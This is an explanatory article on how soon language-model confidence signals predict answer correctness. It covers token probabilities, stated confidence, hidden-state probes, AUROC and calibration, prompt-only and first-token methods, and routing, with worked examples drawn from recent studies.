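# Early confidence signals in language models and how soon they predict whether an answer will be right

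## How an answer is generated and how confidence in it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, so researchers look for measurable quantities that tend to be high when an answer is correct and low when it is not. Many of these are available only once the answer is complete. Early confidence signals are available after the model has processed the question, after it has written the first few words, or partway through a long stretch of reasoning. A good signal would let an operator abandon a failing attempt, or pass a hard question to a stronger model, before the original model finishes its answer.

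### Generating an answer token by token

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the network passes the prompt (the user's text) and the prefix (the answer generated so far) through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position.

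The rest of the calculation, which Hydari and Iqbal set out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), is short. The network takes the last layer's hidden state at the final position, h, multiplies it by a fixed matrix W that has one row per vocabulary entry, and adds a constant for each entry:

z = Wh + b

The numbers in z are the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. The formula uses only one position's vector, but that vector reflects the whole text up to that point, because the layers contain an operation called attention that lets each position draw on earlier ones. A single hidden state is therefore a sensible place to look for signs of whether the answer will be right.

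Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature, and T = 1 leaves the logits as they are. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering T to 0.5 shifts probability toward "all", giving 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02.

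The decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. The chosen token is added to the prefix and the step repeats. Since one different word changes the input to every later step, two sampled attempts at the same question can diverge early and end in different answers. It is therefore normal for a model to answer a question correctly on, say, seven attempts out of ten. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services still return varying outputs at temperature 0. Hydari and Iqbal list the other requests that a server processes in the same batch as one possible cause.

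The model generates tokens one at a time, each depending on the one before, so longer answers take more time and computation. In the question-answering experiments in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026), average answer lengths ranged from about 9 to 43 tokens. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, the working that precedes the final answer. *TRACE* (2026) reports mean trace lengths from 503 tokens for one open model, gpt-oss-120b, to 5,199 for another, QwQ-32B. Outputs are much longer on harder problems. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), which tests code reasoning by requiring formal proofs, recorded median lengths from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens across general-purpose models at their highest effort setting. Few of these attempts produced a correct proof. Stopping a failed attempt of that length early could save nearly all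 of its computation, far more than could be saved on a nine-token answer.

### Three things called confidence

The literature uses the word "confidence" for scores that come from quite different places.

Token confidence is calculated from the next-token probabilities. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. The table below applies three of them to Jurafsky and Martin's four words and, for contrast, to four equally probable words. K is the number of most probable tokens used in the calculation (four here, twenty in the paper's main comparison), and the logarithms are natural.

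| Score for one position | Formula | 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum log probability | log of the largest p | −0.81 | −1.39 |
| Negative entropy | Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | −1.21 | −1.39 |
| Self-certainty | −(1/K) Σ log pⱼ | 1.59 | 1.39 |

Each score is higher for the more peaked distribution. Averaging over a set of positions gives a score for a prefix or a whole answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses another common measure, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. All of these measure how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. If the probability splits between two phrasings of the same correct answer, token confidence is low even though the answer is correct either way. The later fragments of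 a long word score high because the first fragment largely determines the spelling.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a question and its earlier answer, then has it choose one of ten categories, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). In other experiments, the model gives a number. The replies bunch together. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also received high numbers.

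A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on hidden states to predict correctness. The usual form is logistic regression. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

p(correct | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from examples with known outcomes. Experimenters typically fit a separate probe for every layer and position of interest and see where prediction works best. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this with 3,000 trivia questions and trained two sets of probes, one to predict whether the answer was correct and one to predict the confidence the model would state. The two targets are easy to confuse. A probe that predicts stated confidence very well inherits whatever is wrong with stated confidence.

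The methods also differ in what they require. Token confidence uses probabilities the model already computes while generating, so it requires only access to them. Stated confidence works through any chat interface, but the model must generate extra text and, in most set-ups, must already have an answer to rate. A probe takes very little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers to train on.

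### Ranking and calibration

Two properties of a confidence score matter, and a score can have either one without the other.

The first is ranking, and its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer scores higher in five (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every correct answer above every incorrect one give 1.

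Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A calibrated score of 0.8 belongs to answers that are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin. Say a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 22 are right. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.55, the gaps 0.15 and 0.05, and

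ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A related measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower values are better for both measures.

In this example, 67 answers out of 100 are right. An estimator that gave every answer a score of 0.67 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Wang and colleagues make this point about constant scores in general. Dividing every score by ten does not change AUROC but makes calibration much worse. ECE also makes sense only for scores that can be read as probabilities, which rules out a self-certainty of 1.59.

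Even AUROC can shift with small choices in the set-up. Kim and Kang scored the same answers, from five open models on four question sets, in different ways. Stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.702. Token confidence reached 0.568 when they computed it with only the question before the answer, and 0.757 when they used the prompt that had produced the answer. Whether token confidence beats stated confidence therefore depends partly on the prompt used to compute it, which some papers don't report.

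### What an estimator may observe, and what it costs

Zhu and colleagues order methods by how much of the generation process each one observes, which also orders them by how much compute they need. In the table, G is the compute needed to generate one full answer of T tokens. The last column gives average token counts from their experiments with Gemma4-4B, a small Google model, on emrQA, a set of questions about clinical notes.

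| What the estimator observes | Generation cost | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | None | 0 |
| The prompt and the first t tokens, with their logits | About (t/T) × G | 17.8 |
| One full answer, with its logits | G | 21.5 |
| R full answers to the same prompt | R × G | 216.1 |

The prompt-only method here still requires running a small separate model once. A probe on the main model's hidden state at the end of the prompt would belong in the same row, and it adds very little computation if the model is going to answer anyway. At the other extreme, sampling many answers takes much more computation, and the amount of disagreement among them doesn't identify which answer to keep.

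For any row there is a best possible estimator. Let U be the error of the answer, 0 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and let I be the information observed. The best estimator is the expected error given that information:

u*(I) = E[U | I]

This function has the smallest mean squared error of any function of I. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, it is the probability, given I, that the answer is wrong. When I is the prompt alone, it is the model's failure rate on that question, so it is the same for every attempt.

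More information cannot make this ideal estimator worse on average, because the extra information can be ignored. For example, if a model fails on a question half the time, the ideal estimate of the probability of failure from the prompt alone is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 whether the attempt succeeds or fails. If after 100 tokens the attempts fall into two equally common groups, one that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 80% of the time, the estimate moves to 0.2 or 0.8 and the average squared error drops to 0.16. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the amount by which the estimate moved.

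Zhu and colleagues prove the general version. Write Mₜ for the ideal estimate after t tokens. Its moves average out to zero, whatever has happened so far (mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale), and for that reason the cross terms vanish when one squares their sum. The extra squared error from stopping at token t, compared with reading to the end, is then

E[(M_T − Mₜ)²] = E[ Σ (Mₛ − Mₛ₋₁)² ], summing over the remaining tokens s = t+1, …, T

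Stopping early does little harm to the estimate when the remaining tokens would barely have changed it, however many there are. The guarantee holds only on average. In the example, if an attempt from the 20% group fails, its estimate is worse after 100 tokens than it was at the start.

No real estimator is ideal. Real estimators are either fixed formulas or models fitted to a limited number of examples, and extra inputs give a fitted model more accidental patterns to pick up. Hidden states and logits nevertheless help a great deal, because the language model has already done computation that a small classifier could not do itself. An ideal estimator that had the text would gain nothing from them, since for a fixed language model they are functions of the text.

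On clinical questions from emrQA, a confidence score based only on the prompt predicted whether Gemma4-4B would be right better than one based on several full answers. The prompt-only score came from MetaUE, a small network trained by Zhu and colleagues, and reached an AUROC of 0.719. Semantic entropy, a fixed formula that measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.671 after generating about 216 tokens. The grading was rough, since an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. MetaUE's advantage also depended on training with emrQA questions. Versions trained on conversational or news questions reached only 0.598 and 0.580, respectively, on emrQA.

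*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. It studies agents, which are language models that work through a task by taking actions such as running commands. Adding the full record of a run to a predictor that used only the agent's other results on the same task raised its AUROC by 0.029 but worsened its Brier score by 0.0007.

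### Pooled and within-question AUROC

AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones in pairs, and its interpretation depends heavily on whether both answers in a pair belong to the same question. Pooled AUROC uses every correct-incorrect pair from a collection of many questions, while within-question AUROC uses only pairs of attempts at the same question.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. Suppose each attempt's score is the agent's success rate on that task, 0.9 for the easier task and 0.1 for the harder one, so that the score uses no information from the attempt itself.

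| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | Harder task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Success scores higher | 81 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Easier task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Failure scores higher | 0 |

The credits add up to 90, so pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50. The score perfectly separates an easy task from a hard one but gives no information about which attempts within a task will fail.

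The same sum works as a formula. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is 0.18, cross-task AUROC is 81/82, and the total is again 0.90. If n tasks all have the same mix of successes and failures, w is 1/n. Tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails reduce w further. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined one collection of 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each, in which same-task pairs made up about 0.07% of all pairs. A pooled AUROC from a benchmark of that size therefore measures almost only how well a score ranks tasks.

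Many experiments record only one answer per question, which makes w zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that the within-question part then cannot be measured, and that an experimenter can at most test whether a score adds anything to a good estimate of the question's difficulty. With repeated attempts, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift* (2026) reports both the pooled and within-question figures and interprets the gap as the part of the pooled result that comes from ranking problems against each other.

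Pooling can also rank two methods in the wrong order. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of this for collections that mix easy and hard subsets, and likens it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are merged. The Django tasks can illustrate how large the distortion can be. A hypothetical detector gives successes 0.4 and failures 0.1 on the easier task, and successes 0.9 and failures 0.6 on the harder one, so it separates them perfectly within each task. But of the 100 pooled pairs, 81 compare a success on the easier task with a failure on the harder one, and the detector ranks all of these incorrectly, which gives it a pooled AUROC of 0.19.

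Questions that a model always or never answers correctly contribute no pairs, so within-question AUROC describes only the questions where the outcome varies. Papers also average it differently. Zhou and colleagues give each of these questions equal weight, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pairs.

The relevant AUROC depends on the decision. Choosing how many attempts to allow for each question, or which questions to send to a stronger model, requires a score that ranks questions well, as indicated by a high cross-question AUROC. Only within-question AUROC is relevant to deciding whether to stop the current attempt or which of several finished answers to keep, because these decisions concern attempts at a single question.

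## What can be predicted before the first word is written

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the hidden state at the last prompt token can already reflect everything in the question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried to predict from that state whether Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters would answer correctly. They defined P(IK) (IK for "I know") as the probability that a model answers a given question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. Its true value is the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. To estimate it without sampling, they added a value head, a small extra output that turns the hidden state into one number, and trained it on questions with graded answers.

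After training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, P(IK) also helped separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but it was poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, even though the training questions came with neither.

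Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that the value head might learn how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. They compared two models of roughly equal ability that had been trained on different text, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Some of the score is therefore specific to the model, but the effect was too small to remove the concern.

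### How a prompt-only probe is trained

Later studies usually leave the language model unchanged and train only a probe. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest procedure possible:

1. Run each question through the model and store the hidden state at the last token, at several layers.
2. Let the model answer at temperature 0 and mark the answer right or wrong.
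3. At each layer, average the stored vectors for the questions it answered correctly (μ₁) and for those it answered incorrectly (μ₀).
4. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, w = μ₁ − μ₀.
5. Score a new question by how far its hidden state h lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the correct side, and its large second coordinate doesn't affect the score.

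The score ranks questions but is not a probability. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer, then set those questions aside. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. Training took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 2,560 examples worked as well as the full 48,540.

### What carries over from trivia to other subjects

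Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained this probe on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it to other question sets without retraining. They compared it with stated confidence and with a classifier that used an embedding of the question instead of hidden states. The embedding is a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

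| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

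On TriviaQA, the text classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible text classifier, built from many small decision trees, outperformed the probe for all six, with AUROC between 0.83 and 0.90. Anyone who has plenty of graded answers to similar questions may therefore not need hidden states. The probe did better on unfamiliar subjects, where the text classifier lost most of its accuracy. This is better evidence than the TriviaQA result that the probe picks up a signal about the model's own knowledge, because cues tied to the wording of trivia questions would not help with cities or birth years.

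The near-chance results on GSM8K seem to reflect poor transfer rather than the lack of any signal. Probes trained on GSM8K classified its questions with 0.65 to 0.67 accuracy, compared with about 0.50 for probes trained on trivia. The directions learned from the smaller question sets were also mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them captured cues specific to one set.

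Cut-offs transferred less well than rankings. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used it as a yes-or-no classifier with a cut-off chosen on trivia, its accuracy on those questions was 0.50. A probe trained on city questions reached 0.77. An operator who wants to act on such a score in a new subject will need some graded answers from that subject.

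Some models replied "I don't know" without being instructed to, and the questions that prompted this reply had especially low scores. Questions about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein were among the highest-scoring ones that Mistral 7B answered correctly. The score may partly reflect how well known the subject is.

### Mathematics with written working

A written solution takes hundreds of tokens, any of which could contain a mistake, so its outcome may be much harder to predict from the prompt than that of a trivia answer a few tokens long. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three sets of mathematics problems. For each pairing of model and problem set, they collected 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers, half of them correct, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.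 Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict success from the text alone. They repeated the test as the answer grew, up to its full length.

| Model and problem set | BERT, question only | Probe, question only | Probe, half the answer | Probe, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
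| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama, cn-k12 (Chinese school exams) | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

Before generation began, the probe did better than BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test answers, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the smallest of these leads could be due to chance.

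Giving the probe half the answer barely improved its predictions in five of the six cases, and for Llama on Olympiad and cn-k12 even the whole answer helped little. The probe may mostly measure how hard a problem is for the model, which the working does not change. This seems likelier than the model working out its answer early and then just writing it down. Afzal and colleagues did find that hidden states at each stage were more similar to those at the end on these two sets than on AQuA. But when they interrupted Llama halfway through 100 problems from each set and asked for the answer, it matched the eventual one on only 28 Olympiad problems and 42 cn-k12 problems.

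Afzal and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens, which may also have affected the scores. Llama's Olympiad answers averaged 402 tokens, so some attempts probably failed because they reached the limit. A probe can predict some of those failures from the kind of problem. On AQuA, Mistral often ended wrong solutions by remarking that the listed options must be mistaken, which may explain why the probe's accuracy there rose from 67.4% with nine-tenths of the answer to 80.2% with all of it.

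### Code, and what a control for length removes

If difficulty explains much of a probe's success, a crude property of the prompt, such as its length, might predict correctness just as well. Di Cicco (2026) tested prompt length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, using 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and one small model, Qwen3-4B, which solved 40.1% of them at the first attempt. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would solve with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks in each split, since choosing the layer that does best on the test tasks would inflate the result.

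Prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, and kept only the remainders. A probe trained on these still reached 0.842. More flexible models given only the length did no better than 0.657, so a curved relationship with length is unlikely to explain the probe's higher score.

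However, length is a weak stand-in for difficulty. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study did not check how well the probe ranked tasks within a tier. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline on LiveCodeBench: a linear model of which words appear in the prompt, with rarer words weighted more heavily. Its AUROC was as high as 0.86 for some models, while the paper's best probe reached 0.91. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the wording of a programming task may account for much of what a probe detects.

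Di Cicco also gave the model up to four more tries at each of the 266 tasks it had failed, showing it its earlier code and the error message each time. It solved only 20 of them. Most of these tasks seem to be either within the model's ability or beyond it, which is the easiest situation for a predictor that has only the prompt.

### Human difficulty, model difficulty and reasoning effort

Lugoloobi and colleagues then tested the objection Kadavath and colleagues had raised, using about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition for school students. Each problem had a human difficulty rating, calculated from students' results much as a chess rating is calculated from wins and losses. They sampled several answers per problem from each model to estimate the model's success rate. They trained separate probes to predict the human rating and the model's success rate, and measured the rank correlation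 between predicted and actual values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

The probes on the models' hidden states predicted how hard students find a question with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but they predicted the models' own success rates with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The probes trained on model outcomes still predicted the models' failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so they picked up more than general difficulty.

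Predictions of whether the model would answer correctly got worse when it reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the open model gpt-oss-20b at each of its three reasoning-effort settings to predict whether the most common of five sampled answers would be correct. They averaged the results over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Reasoning effort | Share correct | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network | AUROC, words in the prompt |
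|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probes clearly do worse at high effort, but the cause is uncertain. Long reasoning may leave more of the outcome to be decided after the prompt. But the neural network's 0.76 at high effort suggests that the information was still present in a form that a linear probe could not use. On the competition problems, however, where the target was the success rate, the same type of network did much worse than the linear probe at high effort, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40. A probe also has few failures to learn from when the model gets 92% right.

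Even imperfect probes were useful for routing, the choice of which model should handle a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each question to the model with the highest value of

p̂ − λc

where p̂ is the success probability from that model's probe, c is the model's average cost scaled to between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort for about 70% less. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it matched the best model's 93.3% at a cost of $1.15 instead of $1.75. The costs c covered only generated text. Each probe requires its own model's hidden state, so the router also has to run the prompt through every model in the pool.

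### How much the answer itself adds

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares the same kinds of confidence before and after the answer, on nine question sets covering facts, logic and mathematics. The first prompt asks the model to consider, without solving the problem, how many steps the problem needs and how its attempt might fail, and then to state its confidence as a percentage. The model then answers at temperature 0, and a second prompt asks how likely the answer is to be right. The hidden state at the end of each confidence prompt is the input to a probe. The table gives AUROC averaged over five open models. The "imitation" column refers to a predictor explained below.

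| Domain | Stated, before | Stated, after | Probe, before | Imitation, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The probe's AUROC rose by 0.060 for facts, 0.094 for logic and 0.034 for mathematics after the model answered. The AUROC of stated confidence rose by 0.03 to 0.05. In every domain, the probe had a higher AUROC before the answer than stated confidence had after it.

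Mathematics gained least, which is odd because a written solution can contain visible errors. Perhaps a linear probe at a single position cannot detect a faulty calculation. Two commercial models, for which only stated confidence was available, gave mixed results. On mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 after, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.72 to 0.75. On logic, Claude's fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

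A probe that needs the finished answer comes too late to save any generation, and in these experiments it took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as one that needs only the question. The paper therefore trains a predictor to imitate the later probe from the earlier hidden state. The post-answer probe first assigns each training question a probability of correctness, tᵢ. A second linear predictor receives only the hidden state from before the answer, and training adjusts its output ĉᵢ to minimise

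Σ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)²

Only this second predictor runs in use. Its advantage comes from training on the post-answer probe's scores instead of grades. A grade is either 0 or 1, but the probe might score one correct answer 0.95 and another 0.55, which gives the predictor more information about each example. The method can't add information to the earlier hidden state, which the ordinary pre-answer probe also reads, so any improvement comes from using that state better.

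Based on the averages in the table, the imitation recovered 58% of the gain from answering on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. The paper gives 66.1%, 58.5% and 31.7%, which do not follow from those averages, possibly because it calculated a percentage for each model or question set and then averaged the percentages. Mathematics is lowest in both sets of figures. Calibration improved by a similar proportion. In a smaller comparison with 600 training questions, the imitation closed about half to two-thirds of the gap in expected calibration error between the probes before and after the answer.

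The method also appears to need very little data once the post-answer probe that supplies its targets has been trained. With 25 training examples, its calibration error averaged 0.265 across the five models, against 0.303 for an ordinary pre-answer probe. The post-answer probe had learned from the full training set, so the method indirectly drew on many more than 25 graded answers. With 500 examples, it kept a modest advantage on new question sets from the same domain, at 0.273 against 0.306. Across domains, for instance from facts to mathematics, both methods failed, as the trivia probes did on GSM8K. Their calibration errors were 0.55 or more, too large for either to be useful as a probability.

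### Two attempts at the same question

Every attempt at a question starts from the same hidden state, so a score computed from the prompt alone, whether by a probe or by a separate network such as MetaUE, is the same for every attempt. Its within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, and a better probe or more training data cannot change this.

The limit also affects pooled AUROC when answers are sampled. Imagine a perfect prompt-only score, equal to the model's true success rate p on each question. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, correct answers come from questions with density 2p and incorrect ones from questions with density 2(1 − p). The chance that the correct answer in a random pair has the higher score is

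∫₀¹ 2p (2p − p²) dp = 5/6

or about 0.83. If half the questions have a success rate of 95% and the other half 5%, the same perfect score reaches 0.95. If every question has a success rate of 70%, it gets 0.5. A prompt-only probe can therefore have a higher AUROC on one benchmark than on another just because the questions there divide more sharply into those the model can answer and those it cannot.

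Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Afzal and colleagues, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* all generated one answer per question at temperature 0. As Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note, sampling would make the outcome partly random, so no classifier could predict it perfectly from the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled repeatedly but combined the samples into a single label for each question. None of these results can therefore show whether a particular attempt will fail when another would succeed.

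## The first words of a short answer

In a short factual answer, the first meaningful token often determines the rest. If a model starts its answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?" with "William", the remaining tokens mostly complete the name. The probabilities for that first token therefore show how strongly the model favours one answer over others.

### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turn those probabilities into a score:

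1. Let the model answer with greedy decoding.
2. Skip any opening spaces, punctuation and stock phrases such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content.
3. Take the 100 largest probabilities at that position and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. Compute their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and divide it by log 100, the highest entropy that 100 probabilities can have.
5. Subtract the result from 1.

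first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between two names has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, and log 100 is 4.61, so the score is 1 − 0.69/4.61, or about 0.85. An even split between ten names scores 0.50.

The score ranks answers but is not the probability that an answer is correct. An even split between two names scores 0.85, although a model that sampled from it would be right at most half the time. The ranking can also be surprising. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 99 share the rest equally, the score is 0.83, slightly lower than for the even split.

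Like other kinds of token confidence, the score drops when the model splits probability between two phrasings of the same answer. It can also be high when the model splits probability between different answers that start with the same word, such as John Adams and John Tyler.

### Comparison with agreement among samples

A common alternative is to sample several answers and see how often they agree. Gabriel and Wang's main baseline, semantic agreement, compares the greedy answer with ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. A separate model groups answers that imply each other, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" would count as the same answer. The score is the share of the ten samples that fall into the greedy answer's group.

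The test used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered them in as few words as possible, and a larger model graded the answers. The table gives AUROC for each score.

| Questions and model | Share correct | Stated confidence | Semantic agreement | First-token confidence |
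|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 25% | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Mean | 42% | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

First-token confidence had a higher AUROC than semantic agreement in all six cases, but some of the differences were small. Gabriel and Wang tested them by resampling the questions 1,000 times and found three of the six statistically significant at the 5% level. They therefore describe the two methods as roughly equal in accuracy. First-token confidence clearly takes less computation, since it requires one answer instead of eleven and no second model to compare answers.

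It makes sense that a single position can do as well as ten samples, because sampling gives only a noisy estimate of probabilities that can be read directly at that position. If 70% of the probability is on answers starting with one name, about seven samples in ten will start with it, but the observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Agreement among ten samples can also take only eleven values, so many answers tie. In line with this, first-token confidence did significantly better in all six cases than a simpler baseline that only checked whether the samples began with the same word.

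Sampling still adds some information. When Gabriel and Wang combined first-token confidence with semantic agreement in a logistic regression, AUROC rose by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone, with gains from 0.009 to 0.045. They consider this a small gain, but it is nearly as large as the 0.027 by which first-token confidence beats semantic agreement on average. The largest gain was for Mistral on TriviaQA, where answers are longer and vary more in wording, so the first token may determine less of the answer.

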